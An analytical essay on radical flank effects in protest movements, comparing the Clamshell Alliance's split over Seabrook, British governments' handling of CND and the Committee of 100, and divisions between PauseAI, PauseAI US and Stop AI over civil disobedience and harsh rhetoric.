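Everyone who joined the 1977 occupation had to attend five to seven hours of training in nonviolence. According to Clamshell Alliance's *Seabrook* (2024), the organizers gave all their plans to the police, the National Guard and the power company beforehand. Many of those arrested refused bail, and the state held them for up to two weeks in National Guard armories, where they kept making decisions together. The governor released them on favourable terms. Within a year, activists elsewhere in the country had founded about three dozen similar alliances. In The Boston Globe's *Legacy of Seabrook nuclear protest debated* (2017), a historian at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives the movement much of the credit for stopping plans to build as many as 1,000 reactors.

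The Alliance planned a much larger occupation for June 1978, and by May more than 5,000 people had completed the training. Then the state's attorney general, Tom Rath, offered the site for a legal three-day rally if everyone left afterwards. Local media had been calling the protesters "terrorists", and some residents had received threats of retaliation if they let occupiers camp on their land. The Alliance's Coordinating Committee feared that the Alliance would lose the remaining support of local landowners if it refused the offer, so the committee accepted.

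About ten times as many people came to the rally as had joined the 1977 occupation. According to NH Radical History, they included many local residents who would have stayed away from civil disobedience. But the militants had helped the moderates draw this crowd. The 1977 arrests had made Seabrook famous, and Rath made the offer only because thousands of people were preparing to break the law.

Many activists who had trained for the occupation were furious because the rally had done nothing visible to stop construction and the Coordinating Committee had accepted it without the members' agreement. Some of these activists formed a caucus called Clams for Democracy.

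### How consensus let a minority block the Alliance

Downey attended Alliance meetings in 1978 and 1979, interviewed former members in 1982, and copied more than 300 pages of minutes and other papers that were rotting in a Massachusetts barn. This evidence shows how the Alliance's procedure led its leaders to bypass it:

1. A major decision needed agreement at local, regional and Alliance-wide meetings. The "spokespersons" who carried local decisions upwards had no authority to change them.
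2. Any member with "serious, principled objections" could block a proposal. Members with milder doubts could stand aside.
3. A new proposal had to go back to the local groups, so an Alliance-wide decision took at least two months.
4. Rath's offer came too late for this. The Coordinating Committee had to decide by itself or let the offer lapse.
5. The Committee had no right to decide under the Alliance's own rules. Opponents could therefore attack its decision as a seizure of power as well as a mistake.

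Consensus also gets harder as a group grows. Suppose each person at a meeting independently has a 1 percent chance of objecting strongly enough to block a proposal. The proposal would pass 82 percent of the time in a meeting of 20 people, but only 22 percent of the time in a meeting of 150. Real meetings do better because people talk each other out of objections, but that takes time, and members complained of "consensus by attrition", in which the people who stayed longest decided. An infiltrator could also block any proposal by disagreeing, and Downey reports that disruptive individuals did this several times.

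A veto protects the existing plan, so it can help either wing. In May 1978 that plan was an occupation, and under the rules the militants could have blocked the rally. A year later the militants wanted a change, and the moderates could block it.

At a congress in January 1979, members considered 55 proposals and passed none. More than 150 people met again in March in Worcester, Massachusetts, to save the Alliance. Many wanted to let an 80 percent majority decide when a meeting was hopelessly deadlocked, but one participant found it "shocking" that this could mean overruling 30 people. During the final discussion, which lasted over two hours, the "vibes-watcher", whose job was to monitor the mood, complained that 23 men and only 7 women had spoken. The participants settled on 90 percent. Five people still had formal objections, but each agreed not to block the decision, and people cheered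 and hugged.

Under the new rule, a lone objector could no longer stop a proposal, but a faction could. At a meeting of 150, 16 people were enough.

### The quarrel over fences and the breakaway Coalition

The militants, whom members called the "action faction", had lost patience with being arrested. They thought the 1977 occupation had succeeded only because the authorities let people onto the site and then set high bail, and that the state would not make those mistakes again. At the next congress, in June 1979, they proposed cutting through the fences and wearing helmets and gas masks. Others replied that cutting fences was violent and that protective clothing would provoke the police. Neither side had the required 90 percent. The Alliance agreed to endorse the occupation if it was organized under another name, and the militants founded the Coalition for Direct Action at Seabrook.

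Many of the fence-cutters lived around Boston, according to NH Radical History. They could go home after a confrontation, while Seabrook's residents had to keep living beside people who supported the plant. Midnight Notes' *Strange Victories* (1985), a left-wing critique written in 1979, describes a similar divide, arguing that rural opposition usually stopped at lawsuits and petitions unless educated people had moved in from the cities. Local people were not all moderates, though, since all 18 people arrested at the first occupation lived in New Hampshire.

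The Coalition adopted a 75 percent rule, which Downey says a small group simply announced. The rule let it make decisions, but police still kept protesters off the site. In October 1979, 400 police used water cannons, tear gas and sometimes clubs to keep out 3,000 people. The following May, 900 police easily drove back 1,800. NH Radical History describes protesters with wooden shields, bolt-cutters and grappling hooks, and says that this time the public thought better of the state than of the demonstrators. It was written by someone who was on the Alliance's staff around the time of the split, and it cites no poll, so it is weak evidence of public opinion, though the claim seems likely enough.

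The Alliance had already begun to collapse before the Coalition acted, so the Coalition's actions did not cause the collapse. The Alliance's own rally in June 1979, four months before the Coalition first tried to occupy the site, attracted only several hundred people and left the Alliance deeply in debt. The public was still interested in nuclear power after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania that March, and at least 50,000 people marched in Washington in May. The long quarrel probably drove some supporters away, though others may have preferred to protest elsewhere. By the end of 1981 both groups had more or less stopped meeting.

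### Explanations of the split

According to Downey's summary, the sociologist Steven Barkan argued in 1979 that a protest group needs both public support and internal solidarity. The Alliance had too few people to disrupt nuclear plants seriously, so it depended on the public, and its efforts to please the public weakened solidarity among its members.

Downey objects that the Alliance was weak partly by choice. If the 20,000 people at the 1978 rally had been willing to use bombs, they could have caused enormous disruption. The Alliance ruled this out because its members wanted to be a community of equals as well as to stop the plant. One former member said the success of the process "was sort of a goal". The two aims conflicted when the need for consensus hindered action and members had to ignore it to act.

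The example of the bombs isn't convincing, since many of the 20,000 came because the rally was legal. Barkan's and Downey's accounts could both be right. Barkan explains the Coordinating Committee's decision well, because the committee was worried about losing the landowners. But Downey better explains why members spent an exhausting weekend lowering the threshold for decisions from unanimity to 90 percent, when a simple majority would have let them act.

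William Gamson's study of American protest groups suggests that the Alliance's structure made a split more likely. According to Kretschmer, Gamson found that decentralized groups split much more easily than centralized groups with a clear hierarchy. This may be partly because people who distrust leaders choose loose structures and are also quick to leave. Some of the Alliance's founders were veterans of the movement against the Vietnam War who had come to dislike its hierarchies. However, a hierarchy does not always prevent splits, since CND had an executive and still lost Russell to the Committee of 100.

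### Claims and tactics across the anti-nuclear movement

The Alliance was only one group. In *Claim Specialization, Tactical Diversity and the Protest Environment*, Piazza and Wang (2020) studied protests against planned reactors across the United States and found that protests were more likely to succeed if they kept to the nuclear issue and used a wider range of tactics. The details are in an earlier version of the study, in Piazza's *Firm Behavior and the Emergence of Activism in Stigmatized Industries* (2016).

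The researchers started with 241 reactors and 341 protests against nuclear power that the New York Times reported between 1960 and 1995. They paired each protest with every unfinished reactor within 100 miles, which gave them 1,169 pairs. They then estimated how quickly utilities cancelled the reactors, treating completion as the competing outcome. They controlled for factors such as the protest's size, its distance from the reactor and the number of earlier protests nearby.

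Utilities cancelled 73 percent of the reactors that had faced a protest within 100 miles and 23 percent of those that had not. Protest may not have caused the difference. Protests became common in the late 1970s, when costs were rising and electricity demand was growing more slowly than expected, so many reactors might have been cancelled anyway.

In the full model, protests that raised one issue besides nuclear power were associated with a cancellation rate about 43 percent lower than protests that raised none. Using two tactics instead of one was associated with a rate about 12 percent higher. Disruptive tactics, such as trespassing, were associated with a slightly lower rate, so the increase was only about 4 percent when the second tactic was disruptive.

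The finding about issues supports the moderates in the freeze campaign who wanted a narrow demand. Barkan had noticed the same dispute among opponents of nuclear power. Some activists wanted to link the cause to socialism or gay rights, and the nuclear industry used those links to question the movement's real aims.

The finding about tactics is less useful for judging radical flanks because Piazza and Wang counted the tactics used at each protest. A rally by one group and a blockade by another a week later would count as two protests with one tactic each. At most, their results suggest that variety helps and that disruption adds little. The results also look more certain than they are, because the 1,169 pairs involve only 112 reactors and many protests appear repeatedly.

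The company planned two reactors at Seabrook. It cancelled one, and the other began operating in 1990, after the project had cost nearly seven times the original estimate and driven its main owner into bankruptcy. The same Clamshell protests would therefore count as a success against the cancelled reactor and a failure against the one that opened.

### Whether an earlier split would have helped

Kretschmer argues that activists are too afraid of splits. A growing movement attracts people who want different things, and separate groups can give each of them a way to take part. Activists also tend to notice quarrels when a movement is already shrinking, and then blame the quarrels for the decline. In Kretschmer's view, groups that can't settle their differences can part amicably and cooperate when it suits them.

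The Alliance split fairly amicably, but neither group survived. The split is still a poor test of what an early and orderly separation could have done, because it came after a year of bitter argument, when the Alliance had already lost much of its support. In 1977 and early 1978 the Alliance had plenty of volunteers, perhaps enough for two organizations. The Coalition's first attempt drew 3,000 people, more than the 1977 occupation, so direct action still had support even after the quarrel.

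Separate organizations would also have made it easier for the public to tell the moderates from the radicals. Kretschmer cites a study of the campaign to put women's equality into the Texas constitution, in which moderate feminists won over conservative legislators by presenting the movement's radicals as their enemies. The Clamshell moderates did nearly the opposite by endorsing an occupation whose tactics they had just refused to adopt. The endorsement kept relations between the two groups peaceful but exposed the Alliance to blame for protests it no longer controlled.

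An early split would also have had a drawback. Rath's offer depended on everyone leaving the site when the rally ended. If the militants had already formed their own organization by May 1978, the moderates could have accepted the offer without breaking any rules, but they could not have promised that the militants would leave.

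## Whether governments favoured moderates over militants

In 1978 New Hampshire's attorney general offered the Clamshell Alliance a legal rally because thousands of people were preparing to occupy the Seabrook site. Officials who want disruption to stop may give moderates a meeting, a permit or a policy change that they would otherwise have refused. Militants can therefore help moderates even when the public dislikes both groups.

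### How the bargaining route works

The argument has four premises:

1. Officials fear what the militants will do. If the police can easily contain the militants, officials have little reason to offer anyone anything.
2. Officials can tell the two wings apart. Otherwise a favour to the moderates looks to them like a reward for breaking the law.
3. Officials believe that a concession to the moderates will calm things down. If the militants are going to carry on regardless, officials give something up and get nothing for it.
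4. Officials have something to offer that the moderates would accept. They can't make a deal with people who want only the thing the government is determined to keep.

The effect occurs only if all four of these premises are true. If each were true 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four would be true only 24 percent of the time.

The second and third premises also tend to conflict. A moderate group that can call off the militants probably has close ties to them, so officials find it harder to treat the two as separate. New Hampshire's attorney general avoided this problem only because both wings belonged to the Alliance.

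Even if officials do favour the moderates, it is a radical flank effect only if the militants are the reason.

### Texas feminists, Vietnam votes and American dams

The Texas case that Kretschmer cites, in which moderate feminists distanced themselves from radicals to win over politicians, comes from *Are You One of Those Women?* by McCammon, Bergner and Arch (2015). They studied the movement from the late 1950s to the early 1970s and concluded that this conflict produced a radical flank effect and helped the movement win an equal rights amendment to the state constitution. On this account, the moderates made the second premise true by distancing themselves from the radicals.

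According to the University of Texas School of Law's *Texas Equal Rights Amendment*, the moderate Texas Federation of Business and Professional Women's Clubs was behind the state's amendment, which legislators first introduced more than a decade before voters approved it in 1972. We would expect such a delay if the moderates needed radicals to make them acceptable. But Congress also passed a federal equal rights amendment in 1972, so the idea was gaining support well beyond Texas, and one state's history can't show whether that support or the radicals mattered more.

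*The War at Home* (McAdam and Su, 2002) compared protests reported in the New York Times between 1965 and 1973 with votes in the US Congress on the Vietnam War. Protests that involved violence by demonstrators or damage to property were associated with more support for peace in those votes, but with fewer votes held. Large demonstrations were associated with more votes but less support for peace. McAdam and Su call their results somewhat mixed.

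Their findings give some support to the first premise, since frightening protests may have swayed some legislators, but they don't show that legislators rewarded moderate organizations. A Congress that was friendlier but voted less often would have been a mixed result for moderate lobbyists.

*The Radical Flank Revisited* (Grandy and Hiatt, 2023) is the most direct test of the bargaining route. Grandy and Hiatt followed 778 applications for licences to run hydroelectric plants in the United States between 1987 and 2019. Environmentalists opposed many of the plants by filing formal objections or protesting. Grandy and Hiatt argue that objections alone give regulators little reason to act, while protesters usually demand more than regulators can grant. Regulators who face both can settle with the objectors and hope the protests end.

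The results depended on how much freedom state law gave the regulators. Where regulators had a lot of freedom, applications that faced both protests and objections took about 90 percent longer to approve, or more than four extra years for an average application. Where they had little, such applications were approved 33 percent faster. Grandy and Hiatt argue that regulators with more freedom get the blame for unpopular decisions, so protests threaten their reputations. Regulators with less freedom can blame the politicians who wrote the law, and those politicians can dismiss all the opponents as extremists.

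This is suggestive, but only about 106 of the 5,885 observations (1.8 percent) involved both kinds of opposition. Grandy and Hiatt found no clear effect when they analysed all the states together. A delay also pleases both objectors and protesters, so it doesn't show that regulators favoured the moderates. They also counted any protest as radical, which would put CND's Easter march in the same category as a sit-down.

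It is hard to say what the theory predicts for Britain. Like the regulators who made concessions, ministers had plenty of freedom over whom to meet and what to offer. But they were also elected politicians, who, according to the theory, gain by treating the whole movement as extreme.

### Macmillan's government, CND and the Committee of 100

In March 1958, a month after CND's launch, the Conservative prime minister Harold Macmillan asked a cabinet colleague how to "exploit the differences between those who oppose our policy", according to CND. He may have meant differences over policy rather than tactics.

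Macmillan's ministers knew that most of the protesters were peaceful. In an April 1958 note, *Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament*, the Home Secretary, R. A. Butler, told Macmillan that the first Aldermaston march had caused no trouble and that the speeches were "moderate in tone". But the government did not reward CND for this. *Hearts and minds* (Cohen, 2019), a study of the government's nuclear propaganda, reports that a few weeks later Butler refused a request from CND's north-west branch to borrow a civil defence poster of an exploding hydrogen bomb. He wrote that the government must take "NO positive action such as this". He also had several civil defence films quietly removed from a public catalogue. Ministers usually refused to meet CND, too.

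The authorities distinguished more carefully between the moderate and militant wings when they policed London. Hansard's *Trafalgar Square Demonstration* records a Conservative MP's complaint in 1961 that police had approved and protected an Easter Monday rally of 20,000 people in Trafalgar Square. The order banning the Committee's procession that September applied only to processions organized by the Committee or on its behalf, and only for 24 hours in part of London. When asked in 1981 for the three narrowest bans of the previous twenty years, a minister included this order in the list (Hansard, 1981).

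This is good evidence for the second premise, but not for a radical flank effect. CND received the treatment any law-abiding group could expect, and its supporters had marched without trouble since 1958, before the Committee of 100 existed.

### Fear of the airfield protests

Ministers were afraid of what might happen at Wethersfield in December 1961. The Independent's *US to Supermac*, based on files released in the 1990s, reports that the Air Ministry warned Macmillan four days before the demonstration. Some of the American aircraft there carried nuclear weapons and were ready for immediate take-off. The Americans had said their sentries would have to open fire if demonstrators approached sensitive areas and ignored orders to stop.

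The government responded with force and obstruction, and offered nobody a concession. The Air Ministry arranged a heavy guard for the base, and the Attorney General's department planned the organizers' arrests. Macmillan's office reported that a bus company had been persuaded not to carry the demonstrators. Randle adds in *Dirty tricks by the busload* that the company had insisted on getting the contract only days earlier, and he suspects that officials arranged this so that the company could cancel at the last moment. Fear gives officials a reason to bargain only if they have no easier way to deal with the threat, and in this case they could use guards, arrests and obstruction instead.

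The British government treated some militants more gently than others. In September a court sent Russell to prison for seven days, which helped to fill Trafalgar Square. In December the Attorney General's department decided not to charge "figureheads like Russell" and to go after "the people really behind this", so younger organizers stood trial under the Official Secrets Act. Ordinary participants faced only charges of obstructing the highway, with a maximum fine of 40 shillings, as an MP complained in Hansard's *Official Secrets Acts Prosecutions* (1962).

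The government spared Russell to avoid making a famous old man a martyr for a second time. Its strategy was to separate the organizers from their celebrities and followers, rather than the Committee from CND. Russell was the Committee's president and wanted to share the blame, so the government was not rewarding him for moderation.

### Tea at Downing Street

The best candidate for a favour to moderates is Macmillan's meeting with six women from CND, whom he received for tea at 10 Downing Street in March 1962, a few weeks after the trial. Diana Collins, the wife of CND's chairman, had requested the meeting by letter in February. Dame Alix Meynell, a retired senior civil servant, led the delegation, and Special Branch, the political section of the police, confirmed that none of the six was a communist. By contrast, in the month of the trial, Macmillan's office had sent Russell and the Committee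 a letter with a copy of a statement, according to the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 60144* (1995).

The timing fits the bargaining route, since the moderates got a meeting while the militants were in prison. But the advice Macmillan received gives other reasons for it. The United States was about to resume nuclear tests, and Iain Macleod, the Conservative Party's chairman, thought that women were especially worried about genetic damage and deserved a sympathetic hearing. He also thought it would look bad to turn away such a strong delegation. None of the advice quoted by Cohen and The Independent suggests that meeting CND would weaken the Committee.

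Macmillan told the women that unilateral action was no solution and conceded nothing. Collins still thought the meeting worthwhile, partly because it got some television coverage. The meeting could be a small positive radical flank effect, but it seems more likely that the women would have got it without the Committee, since their respectability and the new tests were reason enough for Macmillan to see them.

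The fourth premise was the weakest in this period. Macmillan was not going to accept unilateral disarmament, but he was much warmer towards a petition from 42,000 women who wanted testing to end and all countries to disarm. He said that parts of it were "not taking the most extreme view" and that it was very much in line with his own policy (Hansard, 1962). An MP described the signatories as belonging to no organized group. If militancy made ministers look for reasonable people to talk to, these women could have benefited, and CND might have seemed nearly as extreme as the Committee.

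By 1962 ministers also had little reason to believe the third premise. Collins's husband had condemned the Committee from the beginning, but it had carried on.

### Whether ministers blurred the two wings in public

A government that does not want to bargain may prefer to hold the whole movement responsible for its militants. One possible example comes from the week of the Wethersfield protest, when a Home Office minister, David Renton, told Parliament about the Committee's plans for the airfields and then mentioned demonstrations in Bristol and other cities that might break the law. An MP who said he did not support CND objected that its marchers in Bristol had promised to be orderly, and asked why the minister had linked them with the airfields (Hansard, 1961).

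Renton replied that the people planning the airfield protests had mentioned Bristol themselves, and the Committee did hold a protest there that day. The MP may have confused the two groups, or Renton may have been happy to leave the difference unclear. In the same exchange George Brown, a senior Labour politician, said that people could sit in Trafalgar Square as long as they liked but that entering an airfield was dangerous. He was distinguishing between two kinds of civil disobedience, not comparing either with CND's legal marches.

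Later accounts can exaggerate how much ministers confused the movement's moderate and militant wings. The Independent calls the Committee CND's "direct-action arm" and says that the government used every force at its disposal against CND, but nearly all the newspaper's examples concern the Committee.

### The Thatcher government, Greenham and CND

Margaret Thatcher's ministers feared losing the public debate as well as control of the bases. According to BBC News' *Margaret Thatcher aides used Prince William in media war*, they worried that protests might become "widespread and powerful" enough to keep cruise missiles out of Greenham Common. In a passage quoted by Hudson, John Nott, Defence Secretary until January 1983, had warned of a real possibility that "public opinion runs away from us".

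The British government mostly used different methods against the moderate and militant wings. In March 1983 Nott's successor as Defence Secretary, Michael Heseltine, set up a unit called Defence Secretariat 19 to counter CND's growing influence, according to the Special Branch Files Project. It worked closely with MI5, the domestic security service, and closed that September. Dealing with the Greenham women fell largely to guards and police. The National Archives' *Greenham Common protest*, a Ministry of Defence report from June 1983, describes how about 80 demonstrators cut their way into the base and painted slogans on the runway. The report discusses police warnings, reinforcements and the difficulty of defending the fence, but doesn't mention CND.

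The BBC reports that ministers feared a public backlash if an American soldier shot a protester, so they ordered British troops to be ready to deal with intruders before American soldiers did. The order was a concession of sorts to the women's safety, but not a concession to CND.

Neither wing seems to have received access as an alternative to the other. There is no sign in these records that ministers offered CND talks in order to isolate the camp, and the premises suggest why they might not have bothered:

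- CND was no longer clearly the law-abiding wing. A police report published by the Undercover Policing Inquiry (2023) describes London CND's council voting in early 1983 to support a four-day blockade of an air base.
- CND could not have delivered calm at Greenham. The women would not even let its general secretary bring men to a vigil.
- Ministers had little that CND would accept. They might have sought a British veto over the missiles, as Macmillan's government had obtained for the American Thor missiles in 1958, and most of the public wanted one. But CND wanted the missiles kept out altogether.

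In a speech in April 1983, Heseltine attacked CND's leaders as left-wing activists, ranging from the Labour Party to the Communist Party. With an election coming, linking CND to communism and Labour was probably more useful to a Conservative minister than linking it to the Greenham women's camp.

The surviving papers leave room for doubt about both governments. Someone destroyed a page of Macmillan's file two days before the Wethersfield protest, and a government department still holds a file on the Committee's demonstration at Marham, another air base. *Defence (Public opinion and public debate on nuclear weapons issues)* (2014), the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's catalogue of Thatcher's file on the subject, lists two documents as withheld. A note advising a minister to meet CND because of the militants would be the most direct evidence of bargaining, but none has appeared so far in the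 published accounts of these files.

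## Splits among activists who want to pause or stop AI

Breaking the law has divided activists who want to halt the development of the most advanced AI systems, much as it divided British nuclear disarmament campaigners in 1960. The AI activists fear that companies will build AI more capable than people, lose control of it and cause human extinction. They have also quarrelled over how to speak about those companies' employees, a dispute in which both sides obey the law. Their protests have been tiny compared with the anti-nuclear ones, so it is easier to see how the groups have treated each other than how they have affected public opinion.

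### The break between PauseAI and Stop AI

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. The group wants a temporary pause on training the most powerful AI systems, under an international treaty. It holds legal rallies, lobbies politicians and tries to educate the public. It counts property damage as violence and does not let volunteers trespass or block doors. PauseAI US, led by the former animal welfare activist Holly Elmore, is a separate organization with the same demand.

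Stop AI's two founders, Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, came from PauseAI. An old version of PauseAI's website lists Reichstadter as a team leader, and Kirchner helped to organize one of its protests in 2024. That year they started Stop AI, which practises civil disobedience. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, PauseAI says they split because its leaders would not allow the two to take illegal direct action. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Elmore as saying "I kicked them out."

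If Elmore is right, PauseAI had already decided that it could do without people who insisted on breaking the law, so Stop AI did not really draw its founders away.

PauseAI US has kept further away from law-breakers than CND did, and said in November 2025 that it had not worked with Stop AI since the newer group began. Stop AI has widened the gap by attacking moderates. In February 2025 one of its protesters jumped on stage at a conference of effective altruists, a movement whose donors fund much of the work on AI safety, and called the speaker a murderer. The speaker chaired a trust that helps govern the AI company Anthropic. In 1961 someone could easily go on CND's Easter march and join a sit-down in September, but belonging to both PauseAI and Stop AI would be much more awkward.

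### Arrests, a jail sentence and a missing founder

The table lists the main protests that broke the law or went well beyond an ordinary rally. It draws on Transformer, Goldman, Wilkins's *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (2026), and two 2026 local reports by Brandon Pho, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* and *From hunger strikes to human barricades*.

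| Date | Protest | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Blockade of OpenAI's doors, San Francisco | Stop AI | Three arrests |
| September 2025 | Hunger strikes outside AI companies' offices | Three people, including Reichstadter | No company stopped its work |
| December 2025 | Return to OpenAI despite a court order | Reichstadter | Held in county jail |
| August 2026 | Occupation of a lobby at OpenAI's Washington building | More than 30 students | 13 arrests |
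| November 2026 | Protest at Anthropic's headquarters | AI researchers and local people | Arrests |
| From 23 November 2026 | Hunger strike outside Anthropic | Elliot Callender, with others joining briefly | Still going on 2 December |

Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, was one of the three people arrested at OpenAI in February 2025. In June 2026 a jury convicted her of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse, according to SF District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering With Business After Chaining Doors*. The court sentenced her to 14 days in jail. She would serve seven because each day in jail counted as two, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. She also had to pay fees or do 128 hours of community service, and to stay 20 yards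 away from OpenAI's headquarters.

Kaufmyn began her sentence on 14 August. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) describes her as the first person believed to have been jailed for an anti-AI protest. Reichstadter had already spent time in a cell, so it would be more accurate to call Kaufmyn the first to serve a sentence.

Russell's week in prison in 1961 helped fill Trafalgar Square, but Kaufmyn spoke to a crowd of only about 20 after her sentencing. Punishing a protester can enlarge a movement only if enough people already care about the protester or the cause.

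Stop AI's most serious crisis began inside the group. On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to take shelter after callers warned police that Kirchner had threatened to murder people at its offices. Stop AI had itself alerted the authorities and AI companies. It alleged that a senior member had renounced nonviolence and assaulted another member who had stopped him from trying to buy weapons, and it denounced his actions. Kirchner disappeared, and Goldman reported in April 2026 that he was still missing. It is unclear what, if anything, he meant to do.

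The argument had reportedly started at a meeting about the wording of messages for a demonstration. Stop AI later said that it had removed both of its founders in 2025. So the militant group also had a limit it was prepared to enforce, though it drew the line at violence rather than at law-breaking. But a newspaper reader who saw only that a Stop AI founder had allegedly threatened OpenAI might have concluded that the group tolerated violence.

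### Two organizations called PauseAI

In 2026 the international PauseAI withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's leaders. The split was over language, not lawbreaking, which neither organization supported. PauseAI said it would point out harmful actions but condemned attacks on people's character, which it considered incompatible with nonviolence. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* explains that the organization avoids personal attacks because it thinks they are unethical, whether or not they help the cause. The Plowshares activists similarly had a principle that they would not drop just because it lost them support.

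Elmore has argued that it is wrong to work for AI companies or defend them, and that these companies can too easily ignore polite criticism. In one essay she compared a future reckoning for AI developers to the Nuremberg trials, which some of her critics took as a threat. Her defenders replied that asking for a trial is the opposite of asking for violence, and that people who knowingly endanger everyone should expect to answer for it in court.

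The online debate that followed produced several arguments about whether harsh language helps:

- People who are afraid of being punished may fight harder to keep going, so campaigners should leave them a way to back down.
- Campaigners need safety researchers at AI companies, whose papers they can show to politicians. Those researchers are unlikely to help people who want to put them on trial.
- Someone who speaks very harshly makes it easier for others to speak a little more harshly than before. One participant called this a case of the radical flank effect.
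- A group that refuses to discuss character can't easily warn the public that a company's leader breaks promises.

Another participant reasonably asked for evidence that abrasive moral condemnation had worked for the animal rights movement, where Elmore gained much of her experience. The experiments by Simpson and colleagues do not settle whether it had, because they did not vary how militants spoke about individual people.

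Much of the disagreement is about whether safety researchers who work for AI companies are allies of the movement. Insulting them damages an alliance if they are the movement's most moderate wing, but not if they mainly make dangerous companies look responsible, as Elmore tends to think.

PauseAI had been trying to separate itself from PauseAI US for some time. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a funding appeal by da Rui and Fournes, describes PauseAI US as a distinct entity with a different approach. In a comment on the appeal, one reader doubted that the public sees it that way, because anything good that one PauseAI does reflects well on the other. Presumably, anything bad that one does also reflects badly on the other. An outsider would have to know a lot about the movement to understand that PauseAI had disowned the leaders of PauseAI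 US.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a Molotov cocktail. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder, attempted arson and other offences, according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). PBS's *Attorney says suspect in attack on OpenAI CEO's home* reports that his public defender said the man was mentally ill and called the case a "property crime, at best".

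PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) reports that he had joined its public Discord chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators had flagged one as ambiguous and warned him. Stop AI said he had also joined its forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting.

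An individual attacker whom neither group wanted isn't a radical flank in the sense that Stop AI is, so any harm he did to PauseAI should not be attributed to civil disobedience. But journalists still questioned both groups. Elmore flew to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and reporters asked her about the attack when she landed. She told Goldman that PauseAI US was being "really smeared with a connection to this event".

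CND could not expel people who claimed to support it, and groups that run open internet forums have a similar problem because they cannot vet everyone who joins. PauseAI banned the suspect from its public server after the attack, but his old messages had already linked him to the group.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of both groups, thinks they share some of the blame. She told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalize anxious young people even if the speakers never mention violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology.

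### Protests at Anthropic and the size of legal rallies

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026) reports that AI researchers and local people protested at the company's headquarters that day, and that police arrested some of them.

Four days later Callender, who was 22, began a hunger strike outside the same building. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that he wanted Anthropic to stop working on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He also wanted the company to stop training AI altogether and to spend at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) says he listed eight conditions and promised to end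 the strike if Anthropic met any one of them.

A hunger strike is hard to place on a scale of radical tactics. It can be legal and doesn't obstruct anybody, yet many people would find it more extreme than sitting in a doorway. Callender's demands were also far more extreme than PauseAI's in that he asked a single company to stop by itself. PauseAI thinks a pause by one company or country would not work for long, since competitors would carry on.

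Legal rallies have grown from a very low base. By mid-2026, the largest AI safety protest that da Rui and Fournes knew of had drawn 300 people in London. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that attendance at the British group's protests had doubled about every seven months. If attendance kept growing at that rate from 300, it would match the 12,000 people at the Committee of 100's biggest sit-down after about three years, and the 250,000 who marched in London in October 1981 after nearly six.

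Growth rates calculated from a few small protests are unreliable, because one large turnout can change them a lot. They are also weak evidence about Stop AI's influence. Attendance in Britain grew while Stop AI was blockading offices in California, but AI systems were also becoming much more capable, which would have worried people anyway.

### Whether Stop AI makes PauseAI look moderate

PauseAI meets several of the conditions under which moderates seem most likely to benefit from comparison with militants. It has publicly separated itself from Stop AI, the two groups disagree mainly about tactics, and Stop AI's blockades are nonviolent. If the results of experiments on climate and animal rights groups apply here, reading a clear account of both organizations might make people like PauseAI slightly more.

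Few people get such a clear account. "Pause AI" and "Stop AI" sound like two slogans for one campaign, unlike "CND" and "Committee of 100". Even specialists can blur the differences. After Transformer, a publication devoted to AI, published its guide to the groups, two readers complained that it had wrongly labelled PauseAI as anti-AI, and one pointed out that many of PauseAI's members were fond of technology. Transformer amended the article. People who only skim the headlines are unlikely to distinguish the groups more accurately.

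Elmore told Goldman she expects people to learn more as AI becomes a major national issue, and that it would then be "not so easy to paint [all of us] with one brush". British newspaper readers knew far more about nuclear disarmament in 1984 than Americans know about PauseAI now, but McDonald believes that few of them distinguished CND from Greenham. Knowing about an issue may not be enough for people to tell the groups apart, because they also need some reason to care which group did what.

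The public's idea of a militant AI protester may also come from people outside the pause movement who never mention extinction. In August 2026, students occupied OpenAI's Washington lobby in a protest organized by the climate group Sunrise Movement and another group, QuitGPT. More of them were arrested than at Stop AI's blockade in February 2025. One of their organizers talked about jobs, clean water and technology companies' influence on elections. Wilkins describes AI as an "omni-cause" that attracts people with many different grievances. PauseAI tries to keep its distance from general anti-AI feeling, partly because it fears being seen as hostile to technology.

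PauseAI is also radical in its demands, though its tactics are mild. A worldwide halt to the training of advanced AI is a much bigger demand than safety testing or transparency rules. PauseAI US tells donors that most of its positive impact will probably come from making more moderate measures possible, even without a treaty, which amounts to claiming that its demands make it a radical flank. Simpson and colleagues found that radical demands did little to raise support for a moderate group, which is some evidence against PauseAI US's claim. But they asked about support for the group, and PauseAI US is talking about which policies politicians are willing to consider, so it could still be right.

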